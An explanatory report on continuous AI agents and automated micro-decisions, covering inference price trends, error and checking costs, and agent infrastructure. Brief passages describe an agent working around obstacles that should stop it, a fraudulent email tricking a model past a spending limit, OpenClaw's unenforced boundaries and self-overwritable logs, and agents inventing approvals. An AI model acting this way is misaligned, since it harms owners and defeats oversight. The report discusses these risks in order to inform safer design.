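# Continuous AI agents and high-frequency automated decisions: what cheap inference makes viable, and how reliable it is

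## Two uses of cheap inference: agents that keep running and decisions on every transaction

A language model is a program that continues text. A developer trains it once, at great expense, on a very large body of writing, and customers can then run it on new text as often as they like. Running a trained model to get an output is called inference. Sellers usually charge per million tokens, which are words or fragments of words, for both the text the model reads and the text it writes. A short inference now costs a fraction of a cent, which makes two uses affordable that were hard to justify at higher prices. One is an agent that runs indefinitely and decides for itself when to act. The other is using a model to judge every item in a large stream, such as card payments, social network posts or insurance claims.

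### From a model call to an agent

In a model call, software sends the model a block of text and the model returns a continuation. The model keeps nothing from the exchange after the call ends. A simple chatbot appears to remember a conversation because its software resends the whole conversation with each new message. This works for five minutes of questions and answers, but Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context*, warn that it breaks down over days or weeks. To see why, suppose each exchange adds 200 tokens. Because every call repeats everything that came before, the model reads 11,000 tokens in total over ten exchanges and about a million over a hundred.

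Hannah Moran of Anthropic describes agents as "models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025). A tool is ordinary software that the model can call by writing a request in a set format, for instance to search a mailbox, run code or issue a refund. The surrounding program carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which the program's code fixes the order of the steps and the model only fills them in. An agent chooses each step based on the result of the last one, and developers commonly add a stopping rule, such as a maximum number of rounds, to keep control of it.

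Tom's Guide's *I built a Claude agent to manage my inbox* gives readers an instruction that makes Claude go through their Gmail every hour, draft replies where needed and add invitations to the calendar. Suppose a colleague writes at 9:40 to ask whether Thursday's lunch could move to one o'clock. At ten, a timer starts the program, which sends the model the user's instruction and a list of the available tools. The model returns a request to list the messages that have arrived since nine. The program runs the search and calls the model again with the results. This call and the next two return requests to open the colleague's message, check Thursday in the calendar and, since one o'clock is free, save a draft that accepts. The fifth call returns a one-line summary and no further request, so the loop ends.

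The user still has to read that draft and press send. But calendar entries go in automatically, without anyone checking them, so if the model misreads the date on an invitation, the calendar will have the wrong date.

### Agents with no fixed end

A continuous agent has no fixed end: timers or events start it, and it carries stored information from one stretch of work to the next. It does not run constantly, although companies sell such agents as "always-on" and they feel that way to users. The agent in Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is idle most of the time and uses no tokens while idle. Each stretch of work, called a run, begins when an event arrives and ends when the agent has done a piece of work, saved a record of what happened and become idle again. *Long-running agents*, documentation from Cloudflare, which hosts this kind of software, describes such agents as "durable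 identities, not always-on processes".

So persistence defines these agents more than running time does. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions: the agent must keep an identity across restarts, own lasting information that it can change, and use that information in later actions. An agent that runs once a day passes if yesterday's records shape what it does today, but one that runs around the clock and erases everything between requests fails. What carries over is called state, which includes memory, standing instructions, permissions, promises the agent has made, and effects it has already had on the outside world, such as a half-completed purchase. The paper also counts assistants that run only when a user opens them, provided that they carry state between sessions. The definition above is narrower because it requires that something other than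 a user's message can start the work.

A plain chatbot differs on both counts, since a person starts every exchange and nothing needs to survive the conversation. A single long task is easier to confuse with a continuous agent, partly because people call both "long-running". In *Long-running Agents*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) identifies three meanings of that term: reasoning over many dependent steps, a process that executes for hours or days, and an identity that outlives any single task. A coding agent that works through the night to move a company's software onto a new database may make thousands of model calls, but its work ends when the move is complete. It has the first two properties and lacks the third. Osmani adds that real products tend to blend all three, and how clearly an agent counts as continuous can depend on a small detail. The inbox agent barely qualifies if it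 keeps only the time of its last run, but it clearly qualifies if it also keeps a note that its owner refuses meetings before ten and declines invitations accordingly.

Scripts and agents can both wake on a timer, but an ordinary script typically halts when it meets an error its programmer did not foresee, whereas an agent can try another route, as aicentral notes of Anthropic's scheduled coding agents in *The Agentic Runtime*. Under the definition in *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a system that speaks first because its user set an alarm has not made a proactive decision, since the rule completely fixed the trigger. A proactive decision requires the agent to weigh staying silent against asking, assisting or acting. An inbox agent makes such a decision when it finds two invitations for the same hour and has to decide whether the conflict is worth bothering its owner about.

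### One judgement per case

A micro-decision is an automated judgement on one small case in a very large stream of cases. The term is older than today's language models. Ross and Taylor, in *Managing AI Decision-Making Tools*, take it from Taylor and Raden's book *Smart Enough Systems* and apply it to the millions of choices a digital business makes each day, each about a single customer, product or transaction. No staff could make those choices by hand. People instead set the rules and thresholds that the software applies to each case, which Ross and Taylor call making "decisions about decisions".

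A language model can make a micro-decision in a single call, without a loop. It receives the text of the case and the policy, and returns a verdict, perhaps with a sentence of explanation. Anthropic advises developers that well-prepared single calls are usually enough for many applications.

The obvious comparison is Falcon, software from the American analytics company FICO that has checked card payments for fraud since 1992. Siegel (2024), in *The AI Playbook*, reports that it screens every transaction on 2.6 billion cards, about two-thirds of the world's total. FICO now claims more than four billion. The model takes in each payment as a row in a table, with columns such as the amount, merchant, location, time of day and account history (FICO's published examples), and returns a score for how likely fraud is.

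To learn how to score payments, Falcon needs a great many past payments that somebody has marked as fraudulent or genuine. Siegel calculates that if one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a developer who wants 10,000 examples of fraud has to label ten million payments. FICO avoids most of this expense because cardholders do the labelling for free when they complain about charges they never made or about the bank blocking their own purchases. A company that has a language model judge cases from a written policy can start without labelled examples, but it then lacks the record of right and wrong answers from which FICO can tell how often its model errs.

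### Two borderline cases

Suppose a hotel chain runs a script at two every morning that collects the day's guest reviews, asks a model to summarize them in one call, and emails the summary to the managers. This is a workflow rather than an agent because the code fixes every step, and no information carries over from one night's call to the next. A salesman might well call it an always-on agent, since it runs every night with no end date and a language model writes the summary.

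Now change the script so that it saves each summary and includes it in the next night's prompt. The model still chooses no actions, so the script is still a workflow. But a complaint that the model misread on Monday can now colour the summaries for weeks. Anyone tracing an error would care more about that one change than about what to call the system. (Saving the summaries without feeding them back would have made no difference. Ding and colleagues treat information that a system writes and never reads as inert.)

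A bank's payment investigator is harder to classify because it is an agent that makes micro-decisions. Suppose a conventional scoring system flags a few thousand payments a day, and an agent then spends several minutes on each one. It looks up the merchant, compares the purchase with the cardholder's habits, reads recent complaints, and releases or blocks the payment. One investigation might take thirty model calls, but the result is still a micro-decision because the case is small, just one payment among thousands.

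The agent is also continuous if it carries information from one investigation to the next, for example by keeping notes on merchants that it updates after each case and consults before the next. If it starts each investigation with no record of earlier ones, Ding and colleagues would call it episodic, even if the service has been running for months. An agent can fit both definitions because one concerns what carries over between runs and the other concerns the size and number of the cases.

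### What is old and what language models add

Machines were making cheap decisions about individuals long before language models existed. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) recounts that underwriters once judged each loan application by hand from their own experience, which was slow and costly, and two underwriters could weigh the same facts differently. Credit scoring replaced much of that work with one statistical number, and some lenders decided on the score alone. By 2007 scoring had been widespread for so long that the Federal Reserve could find only limited direct evidence of its effect on access to credit. Other industries also automated decisions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Automated Decision Making Comes of Age* describes companies that build decisions into the normal flow of work, so that nobody has to spot the problem or start the analysis.

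Program trading, the buying and selling of whole baskets of shares at once, is often listed as a precedent too, but it is a weaker one than the other two. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) describes how traders in the 1980s set up computers to place such orders quickly when certain conditions held. One strategy, portfolio insurance, used a model to compute how much of a fund to hold in shares at each price level, which meant selling as prices fell. Dean Furbush, who studied the 1987 crash for the American securities regulator, argues in his Econlib entry on program trading that people made the decisions to buy and sell, and that computers only sped up the process. Carlson's account is partly compatible with this view, since portfolio insurers ran their models only periodically and then traded in batches.

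Cheap, high-volume decisions made without a person are therefore already familiar. Language models change what information those decisions can use. A scoring model needs the same fields for every case, and critics of credit scoring told the Federal Reserve that this excludes information a human underwriter might use, such as a borrower's explanation of why they missed a payment. A language model can read that explanation in the borrower's own letter, along with a photographed receipt or an angry email, but it may not weigh that information well.

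Written reasons are less new than they seem. FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* describes a Reason Reporter that attached reasons to Falcon's scores so that analysts could act on them. A language model goes further by explaining the particular case in ordinary sentences, which a customer or reviewer can dispute. But it generates the explanation in the same way as any other text, and even a convincing explanation does not prove that the decision was based on the reasons it gives.

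The larger change is in the range of possible outputs. A fraud score is a number, and the bank decides in advance what each range of numbers triggers. An agent with access to email and an accounts system can write to the customer, ask for a document, refund half the amount, or combine these in an order that no programmer specified. This is useful in unusual cases, but it also means that an agent can work around an obstacle that should have stopped it. An older program would have halted there and left a visible failure for somebody to fix.

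### How errors accumulate

Errors build up in these systems in three ways. First, they compound along a chain of dependent steps, and Anthropic warns of such "compounding errors" in agents. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, and one failure spoils the result, then $n$ steps succeed with probability $p^n$, so 99% per step leaves about 82% over twenty steps and 37% over a hundred. Second, errors add up across independent decisions. $N$ decisions with an error rate of $e$ produce $N \times e$ mistakes on average, so a judgement that is right 99% of the time gets about 10,000 wrong every day when applied to a million daily payments. Third, errors in stored state persist until somebody or something corrects them. An agent that runs every hour and consults its notes each time will read a false note 168 times in a week, even if it makes no new mistakes. The payment investigator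 with a notebook is exposed to all three, since one misread complaint can lead it to block a genuine purchase, similar mistakes will occur among the day's other few thousand cases, and the misreading can enter the notebook as a fact about the merchant.

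## When a cheaper model makes a task worth automating

Ten thousand wrong judgements a day can still be a good bargain if each mistake costs little and the million judgements together earn enough. To find out, a company can compare the value of handling one case with everything it costs to handle it. Automation pays when

$$v > c + eL + qr$$

where *v* is the value of handling the case and *c* is the cost of inference. The error rate *e* counts the mistakes that remain after any review, and *L* is the average loss from one of them, so errors cost *eL* per case. People review a share *q* of the cases at a cost of *r* each, which adds *qr*. The viability threshold is the point at which the two sides are equal.

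Suppose a second-hand clothes website uses a model to fill in the brand, size and condition of each item from the seller's description, so that buyers can search by those details. The model gets 1% of listings wrong, and a wrong listing costs the site $5 on average, mostly in returned parcels. Staff check 2% of listings at $1 each. Per listing, errors cost 5 cents, reviews cost 2 cents and inference costs 2 cents, for a total of 9 cents. If the site switches to a model that is just as accurate and a hundred times cheaper, inference costs 0.02 cents and the total falls to 7.02 cents. That is only a 22% saving, but it can be enough to make the task worth automating. If better search earns the site an extra 8 cents in commission per listing, the site loses a cent per listing with the first model and makes almost a cent with the cheaper one.

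No employee loses work in this example, since no company would pay a person $1 for a task that earns it 8 cents. Where employees already do the task, *v* is what the company saves by no longer paying them, plus the cost of the mistakes they would have made.

Even a free model would only bring the total down to 7 cents. Halving the error rate would save 2.5 cents, more than the whole inference bill at the old price. If the cheaper model is slightly worse and errors rise from 1% to 1.4%, the extra mistakes cost 2 cents a listing, which cancels the saving.

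How much a price cut matters depends mostly on *L*, so cheaper models mainly open up tasks in which mistakes cost little. Suppose the site also has the model suggest tags for photographs, where a wrong tag costs 10 cents and nobody reviews the tags. The same hundredfold price cut lowers the total cost by 94%, from 2.1 cents to 0.12 cents. If a wrong decision on an insurance claim costs $500, however, a 1% error rate costs $5 a claim, and the insurer would hardly notice what it pays for inference.

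The formula leaves out the setup cost of writing the policy, connecting the software and testing the result. A setup cost of $50,000 adds half a cent per listing if there are ten million listings, but $2.50 per listing if there are twenty thousand. This is one reason automation at these prices suits very large streams of cases.

### How fast prices have fallen

A hundredfold cut in price is realistic. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists GPT-4 Turbo at $15 per million tokens in November 2023 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 18 cents in February 2025. The older model scored 87% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the newer one scored 88%. At those prices, the cost of reading a thousand-token listing fell 83-fold in fifteen months, from 1.5 cents to about 0.02 cents.

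Epoch measured the trend by following the price per token of the cheapest model that had reached a given score on a test. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell 40-fold a year. Epoch doubted that the fastest falls would last, because they were all recent. The method also ignores how many tokens a model needs. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, so they can cost less per token but more per answer.

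*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap by calculating the cost of running a whole test. It multiplies the tokens each model used by the lowest prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025, and keeps only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. For a given score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology, the estimated cost fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5. On competition mathematics it fell 11.7-fold a year. The cost of matching the best GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of matching the weakest fell only 1.7-fold. A company whose task needs only a weak model has therefore probably had most of its savings already.

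A newer series shows a faster fall. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, also tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score, using five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and finds that it has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, reports that by mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for 0.04 cents a question, a roughly 725-fold fall.

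Press reports on Epoch's study add some cautions. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor* notes that the price decline slows from 66% a quarter at first to 32% two years later. At the slower rate, the price falls less than fivefold in a year. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the headline comparison with other technologies rests on one multiple-choice exam. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* adds that, as Epoch concedes, developers can tune models to do well on particular tests without improving them equally at real work. Two models with the same exam score may therefore make quite different numbers of mistakes on the clothing site's listings.

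A company also gets these savings only if it keeps changing models. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that the posted prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Developers rarely cut a model's price and instead release a better model at about the same price. After adjusting for the rising capability of the models on sale, Zhu estimates that the price per token fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. All of that decline came in 2025, with none from January to July 2026.

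A fall of 40% a year is far less than 13-fold, but the two figures measure different things. Zhu's index tracks the price per token across the whole range of models for sale. Roodman tracks the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score, which includes the savings when a model needs fewer tokens. The clothing site's task does not get harder from year to year, so Roodman's approach comes closer to measuring its *c*, as long as the site is willing to switch models.

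Evidence on the price of a completed task is much weaker. Zhu tried to measure it and could not establish any decline. Prices may still have fallen, because Zhu had token counts from only one measurement, in July or August 2026, and applied them to all the earlier months. The data also covered just 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch's estimate of the lowest costs. Gundlach and colleagues measured practical work with SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix faults in real software. Their best estimate is that the cost fell 4.7-fold a year, but with only 13 data points the confidence interval runs from a rise in cost to a 32-fold fall. The precise figures come from exam questions, and the price of the jobs that companies give to agents remains largely unknown.

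A single judgement costs little today, even with an expensive model. Xataka lists Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models on sale in late 2026, at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. At those prices, reading a thousand-token listing and writing a fifty-token answer would cost half a cent, a tenth of what errors cost the clothing site. GPT-5.6 Luna costs even less, at 0.04 cents for an exam question.

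### Why agents' bills rise anyway

Companies that run agents have mostly seen their bills go up. McKinsey's *Is that AI agent worth it?* reports that corporate spending on language models tripled during 2025, and that 93% of respondents to one of its surveys had exceeded their AI budgets. According to the business school IMD, Uber used up its 2026 budget in four months after 5,000 engineers adopted a coding agent that cost $500 to $2,000 per person per month. Part of the increase comes from heavier use, which may be worth the money if engineers find the tool helpful. But the cost of a single job can also rise while tokens get cheaper.

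One reason is that every call resends the whole history. An agent that adds *k* tokens at each of *n* steps therefore reads *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the number of tokens read.

Sellers use caching to reduce the cost of rereading text. They keep a processed copy of text the model has already read and charge less for using it again. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding agents at the list prices of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model. Cached text made up 90% to 94% of all tokens but only 27% to 38% of the bill. Text the model wrote made up about 3% of tokens but half or more of the bill. At those prices, a written token costs about fifty times as much as a cached one, so an agent that thinks at length can cost more than one that reads a lot.

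Making an agent think less to save money can backfire by lowering its success rate. On one fault in an astronomy program, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* found that an agent working from the original bug report succeeded 47% of the time at low thinking effort and 99% at high effort. At 47%, the agent needs about two attempts per success, and a person or another system has to detect the failures. Clearer instructions were a cheaper solution. With a structured description of the fault, the success rate was 99.6% across all the settings.

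Costs are also hard to predict, because an agent chooses its own steps. McKinsey cites a 30-fold difference in cost between runs of the same programming task. A budget based on the average run will be badly wrong if a few runs keep repeating steps without making progress.

The choice of task also affects cost. In a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord about the cost of inference, Epoch AI observes that as models improve, people give them harder work, which often needs more steps. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best model available on their tests became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, even as older levels of performance got cheaper. For example, if the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times more inference, the better score costs ten times more. A company's costs can therefore fall if it is content with last year's results, but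 will rise if it always wants the newest model.

There is some evidence that progress does not depend on higher spending. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an analysis of the longest task, in human working time, that a model has a better than even chance of completing within a budget. For budgets from a quarter down to a thirty-second of what a person would cost, the length of these tasks doubles at a similar pace. So higher spending seems to come largely from what people ask agents to do. However, an even chance of success still leaves half of the jobs undone or wrong, and the buyer has to identify them.

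Continuous agents also cost money when nothing has happened, because every check uses tokens. Maxime Labonne, who works for Liquid AI, a developer of small models, complains that the cost of an agent that checks something every five minutes depends on how often it checks, regardless of how useful the checks are. If an agent reads 5,000 tokens per check at Claude Opus 5.5's price, each check costs 2 cents. Its 288 daily checks cost $5.76, or about $2,100 a year, excluding the tokens it writes. If only ten messages a day matter, that comes to about 58 cents per useful message.

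Labonne proposes running a small model on the customer's own device, which avoids per-token charges. His employer would benefit if customers did this. A simpler solution is to have an ordinary script check for new messages and call the model only when it finds any.

### The argument from nearly free inference

Inference is nearly free for small judgements but not for much agent work, so its price is no reason to expect companies to automate everything soon. In another McKinsey survey, a fifth of respondents said their organisations had limited their use of AI because of its running costs.

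The argument could instead rest on future prices, since agents' work may get cheaper as answering exam questions has. Zhu's latest figures and the slowdown in Epoch's series are both reasons for caution about how quickly that might happen. For small judgements, the speed of further price falls hardly matters any more. The clothing site now spends 0.02 cents out of 7.02 on inference, so another hundredfold fall would cut its costs by less than 0.3%.

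The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that the price of inference is what prevents automation. That was true in the clothing example only because the job was worth between 7 and 9 cents. A job worth 6 cents would be unprofitable even with a free model, and one worth 50 cents was already profitable at the old price. The price of a call never made much difference for the insurance claim, where a mistake costs $500.

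A cheap model's high exam score also doesn't guarantee usable work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report in which the institute tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for an employee. If a reader has to spend an hour fixing an agent's report, the cost of automating the task includes that hour as well as the tokens.

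Defenders of the argument reasonably reply that cheap calls also make checking affordable. At 0.02 cents a call, the site can have a second model examine every listing, or ask the same question several times and use the most common answer. Errors would then fall along with the price of inference, and so would the 7-cent floor.

This works less well for tasks where a person has to review what the second model flags. Suppose the second model catches half of the wrong listings and wrongly flags 2% of the correct ones. Catching those errors saves an average of 2.5 cents per listing and adds 0.02 cents of inference. But the second model flags about 2.5% of all listings, and if a person has to review each of those at $1, the reviews also cost about 2.5 cents per listing, which cancels the saving.

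The site can avoid this expense by leaving the flagged listings blank. It then gives up the 8 cents that each would have earned, or only 0.2 cents averaged over all listings. The total cost falls to about 4.7 cents, so a job worth 6 cents becomes viable. Cheap checking therefore helps most where a company can leave doubtful cases undecided, which a bank cannot do with a payment or an insurer with a claim.

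The second model must also have the information needed to detect the mistake. If a seller lists a small coat as a "medium", repeated calls will all return "medium".

### What checking costs

Once inference is cheap, the cost of checking the answers can determine whether a task is worth automating. That cost takes different forms for small judgements and for longer work.

Checking clothing listings at random is a poor way to remove errors. Each check costs $1, but only one listing in a hundred is wrong and each wrong listing loses $5, so a check prevents 5 cents of losses on average. A check pays for itself only if the listing has at least a 20% chance of being wrong. The flagged listings only broke even because about one in five of them was wrong. The real threshold is higher than 20% because reviewers miss some errors.

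Random checks are still useful because the site needs them to estimate *e* and tell whether the job makes money. If staff check 1,000 listings and find ten errors, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and at 1.4% the site would lose money even with the cheaper model. With 10,000 checks and a hundred errors, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%, which is good enough to decide. But the 10,000 checks cost $10,000, enough to run the model on fifty million listings.

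The cost of testing limits how much a further price cut is worth. Each new model needs its own test because it will make different mistakes from the old one. If inference already costs 0.02 cents a listing, even a free replacement would have to process fifty million listings to recover the cost of a $10,000 test, so a smaller site would do better to keep the old model. Prices may keep falling 13-fold a year, but for tasks like this one the savings will soon be too small to justify testing a new model.

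Some companies pay almost nothing to check a model's decisions because their customers report the errors. FICO's cardholders report fraudulent charges, and the clothing site's buyers send back coats in the wrong size. But some errors go unreported. If the model enters the wrong brand, buyers who search for the right one never see the coat, and the seller may conclude that nobody wanted it.

On longer tasks, the cost of checking multiplies because every attempt has to be checked, including the failures. If an attempt costs *c*, checking it costs *k* and a share *s* of attempts succeed, each good result costs (*c* + *k*)/*s* on average. For example, an agent might charge $1 to attempt a software repair that takes $10 of a programmer's time to check. At the 47% success rate from the astronomy example, each good repair would cost about $23. Free inference would lower that to $21, while a 99%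 success rate would lower it to $11.

If the software has automatic tests that catch a bad repair, *k* is close to zero, and the agent can keep trying, at a dollar per attempt, until it succeeds. Such tests make programming an unusually favourable case for automation. A market report or a legal opinion has no such tests, and checking one properly can mean redoing much of the research.

McKinsey attributes about 60% of the cost of an agent's task to checking, repairing and rechecking answers rather than producing the first one. Much of that work consists of further model calls, which get cheaper as token prices fall, but the part that depends on people does not, so its share of the total cost grows. A company deciding what to automate next may therefore gain more from a cheap way to recognise wrong answers than from another cheap model.

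## How a continuous agent works and what it is used for

When an agent stays in service for months, its operator pays for inference and checking on every run. How often the agent runs, and how much it reads each time, depends largely on the software around the model. According to Anthropic's November 2026 guide, always-on agents use the same loop of model calls and tools as other agents. They differ in the software that wakes them, keeps their records and delivers their work.

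### The cycle of a run

A run starts when a timer goes off or an event arrives, such as an email, a payment notice or a signal from another program. The software opens a session, which is the transcript of messages and tool calls, and the model works through the task. Before the run ends, the agent saves whatever later runs will need.

The agent's computer can sleep too. In *Always-on assistants that are asleep most of the day*, Baeke (2026) describes building a set of personal assistants on small virtual machines that Microsoft's cloud service can suspend. The service saves a snapshot of the disk and, optionally, the working memory, then restores it when the next message comes. The assistants are awake for a few minutes a day. Baeke rejected two simpler designs. In the first, each assistant has a container, a sealed-off software environment, that runs day and night, so the owner pays for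 processor time and memory even though the assistant spends 99% of its time waiting for messages. In the second, each request starts a fresh container that is deleted afterwards. Waiting then costs nothing, but the assistant loses its installed tools and any half-finished spreadsheet.

Anthropic's guide divides the surrounding software into five parts: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

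### The event inbox and timers

Suppose an agent manages someone's email and calendar, and every new message starts a run directly. Two colleagues write in the same second, each asking to meet on Thursday at one. Two runs start, both find the hour free, and both accept. Anthropic warns of competing runs like these and of lost events. If the program crashes just after a message arrives, and it had recorded the event only in its working memory, the agent never handles the message.

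An event inbox prevents both problems. Every source writes its events to a durable list, usually a database table, and a separate program called a worker takes them from there. If the worker handles one event at a time, the second run finds the meeting that the first one entered. The list also records the status of each event, so the worker can find unfinished events after a crash. If a service sends the same notice twice, the software can discard the repeat.

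Handling events one at a time creates queues. Cloudflare's *Autonomous responses* tells developers that the software should wait until no model response is in progress and no approval is outstanding before a timer or an outside message adds to a conversation. The wait has a time limit. Without one, a question a user left unanswered on Friday evening could delay the agent's other work until Monday.

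Timers let an agent act when an expected event doesn't happen. If a client fails to pay an invoice, no event wakes the agent, so it needs an alarm for the day the payment is due. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* warns that an ordinary timer is kept in memory and disappears when the program restarts. The loss is easy to overlook because the only symptom is a missing reminder. The scheduler in Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks* keeps each alarm in a database so that it survives a restart. Developers can set an alarm for a delay, a date, a recurring time such as eight every morning, or a fixed interval.

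### Memory and permissions

Each run starts with only the text that the software gives the model. Resending the whole history gets expensive and, worse, can lead the model to make things up. Saboo and Dong give the example of an agent that guides a new employee through two weeks of paperwork, with pauses of several days while the employee signs documents and a laptop is in the post. They warn that when such an agent resumes after three days and rereads everything, the model frequently invents steps, including approvals that nobody gave. They recommend keeping an explicit record of where the process stands, such as "documents signed Monday, laptop not yet delivered", which leaves the model much less to reconstruct.

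A short record may leave out details that matter later. Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, therefore also keeps the full log of each session outside the text that the model reads. When the software shortens a long conversation to make room, the model can still look up earlier events by their position in the log, but this helps only if something prompts it to look. For example, if a note records that a client prefers Tuesdays but omits that this applied only to March, the model has no reason to search for the client's email explaining this, and any later run that reads the note may wrongly assume the preference still applies.

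Permissions matter more in a continuous agent than in a chatbot because the owner may be asleep when it acts. A developer can write a limit into the model's instructions or into the code that carries out its requests. A model instructed never to spend more than $50 will probably comply, but it could misread a price or act on a fraudulent email announcing that the limit has changed. A payment tool that rejects anything over $50 would block the payment even if the model made one of these mistakes. Managed Agents takes a similar approach to passwords, according to aicentral, by keeping login credentials where the code that the agent writes cannot reach them.

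### The outbox and durable execution

If the agent emails a client about an unpaid invoice and crashes before recording it, it will find no record on its next run and send another reminder. Recording the reminder first doesn't help, because if the agent then crashes before sending the email, the client never gets it.

With an outbox, the software saves the note and the outgoing email in one database operation, so either both are saved or neither is. A separate program, rather than the agent, then sends whatever is waiting. The outbox can also hold a message until morning or until the owner approves it.

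The sending program can still crash between sending a message and marking it as sent. A second reminder is merely embarrassing, but a second payment costs money. Durable execution means saving progress as the work proceeds, so that after a crash the software resumes from the last saved point. Paying a supplier's $400 invoice might go like this:

1. The model decides to pay, and the software saves that decision with a unique key, such as the invoice number.
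2. The software sends the request and the key to the payment service.
3. The service makes the payment and returns a receipt.
4. The software saves the receipt and marks the job as done.

If the crash happens between the third and fourth steps, the saved record holds a decision but no receipt, so the software cannot determine whether the payment went through. It sends the request again with the same key, called an idempotency key. If the payment service has already processed that key, it returns the original receipt instead of paying twice. Cloudflare's software also accepts these keys with incoming events, so a sender can safely resend an event.

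The first step matters more with a language model than in an ordinary program, because running the model again after the crash might produce a different decision, such as two instalments of $200. These instalments would carry new keys, so the payment service would treat them as new payments. To avoid this, the software has to reuse the saved decision.

Saving an agent's progress cannot prevent every duplicate action, because the outside service also has to detect repeated requests. Many email systems don't accept a key that would identify a request as a repeat. The agent can check the sent folder before trying again, but when there is no record to check, the developer has to choose between risking a duplicate and risking an omission.

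The early design of Managed Agents kept the log, the loop and the agent's working environment in one container, so the session was lost when the container failed. Anthropic later separated them. According to aicentral, if the working environment fails now, the software treats this as a failed tool call and can set up a new environment.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) gives another reason to keep the parts separate: the software around a model contains assumptions about the model's weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could read, so the engineers added resets. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this problem, so the resets became useless. An agent in service for years will outlast several models, and each replacement may make some workarounds unnecessary and require new ones.

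### What each wake-up costs

An agent on a 30-minute timer runs 48 times a day. Suppose each run makes five model calls, the first reading 3,000 tokens of instructions and notes and each later call reading 500 more than the one before, for a total of 20,000 tokens. The agent then reads 960,000 tokens a day, which costs $1.92 at $2 per million tokens and just under $0.10 at $0.10 per million, or about $700 and $35 a year. If each run also writes 500 tokens, at five times the price of reading, the daily cost rises by 24 cents with the more expensive model and by about a cent with the cheaper one.

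Checking less often saves money but delays the response. A message that arrives at a random moment waits 15 minutes on average if the agent checks every half hour, and two hours if it checks every four hours.

The owner could also use the cheap model for all 48 checks and call the expensive one only when there is work to do. If that happens three times a day, the day's reading costs about 22 cents in total. But the expensive model never receives the messages that the cheap one filters out, so the owner relies on the weaker model to identify the ones that matter.

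When tokens are this cheap, renting the computer can cost more than the inference. According to aicentral, Managed Agents costs eight cents per session-hour, on top of tokens. If each of the 48 runs takes two minutes, that adds 13 cents a day, which is more than the cheaper model's tokens cost. A session that ran all day would add $1.92, as much as the expensive model's tokens cost.

Anthropic attributes the renewed interest in always-on agents partly to falling costs. It says Opus 5.5 was 78% cheaper per solved task than its predecessor, Opus 5, on one benchmark of long coding tasks, and that the saving on ordinary work was 40%. These are the company's figures for its own product, and a long coding task is quite unlike checking a mailbox every half hour, where most runs may find nothing to do.

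### OpenClaw's heartbeat

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, Ge (2026) examined its code as it stood in March 2026. A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default, as in the example above. Chat messages and signals from other services can also wake it. All these triggers pass through a program called the gateway, which queues them so that runs don't interfere with one another, according to the blog Alpha Insights.

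OpenClaw stores its memory in ordinary text files, which the owner can open and read, and indexes them for search. Another text file, SOUL.md, describes how the agent should behave, under the headings Core Truths, Boundaries and Vibe. OpenClaw adds this file to the prompt for every model call. If the file were 1,000 tokens long, an agent that runs 48 times a day and makes five calls per run would read 240,000 tokens of it a day, a quarter of the total in the example.

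Ge's main criticism is that the Boundaries section is only an instruction to the model. In the version Ge examined, no code enforced it, and a cleverly written message could get the model to ignore it. OpenClaw could isolate the agent from the rest of the computer, but this setting was off by default. Users can extend the agent with add-ons called skills, but nothing verified the permissions each skill declared for itself. The agent could also overwrite its own logs. These findings may be out of date, since OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) comes with documentation on writing policy as code and on identity and roles.

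The software is free to download, but keeping it running takes work. ClawBeat's *Why We Handed Our Agent’s Infrastructure to Anthropic* (2026) summarises how the company Every ran dozens of OpenClaw agents on rented machines. Staff had to monitor them constantly, repair crashes by hand and renew expired logins. Every has since moved to Managed Agents. One company's trouble with dozens of agents is weak evidence of what a hobbyist with one would face, but the cost of automation should include this labour as well as the tokens.

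### The products of 2026

The largest AI companies now sell agents that spare the user this work. Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, OpenAI introduced its dots on 29 September, and Anthropic opened a preview of Claude Duet on 21 October. Google has Gemini Spark. All four run in their developers' clouds, so they keep working when the user's phone is off. News coverage of them mostly repeats the companies' claims.

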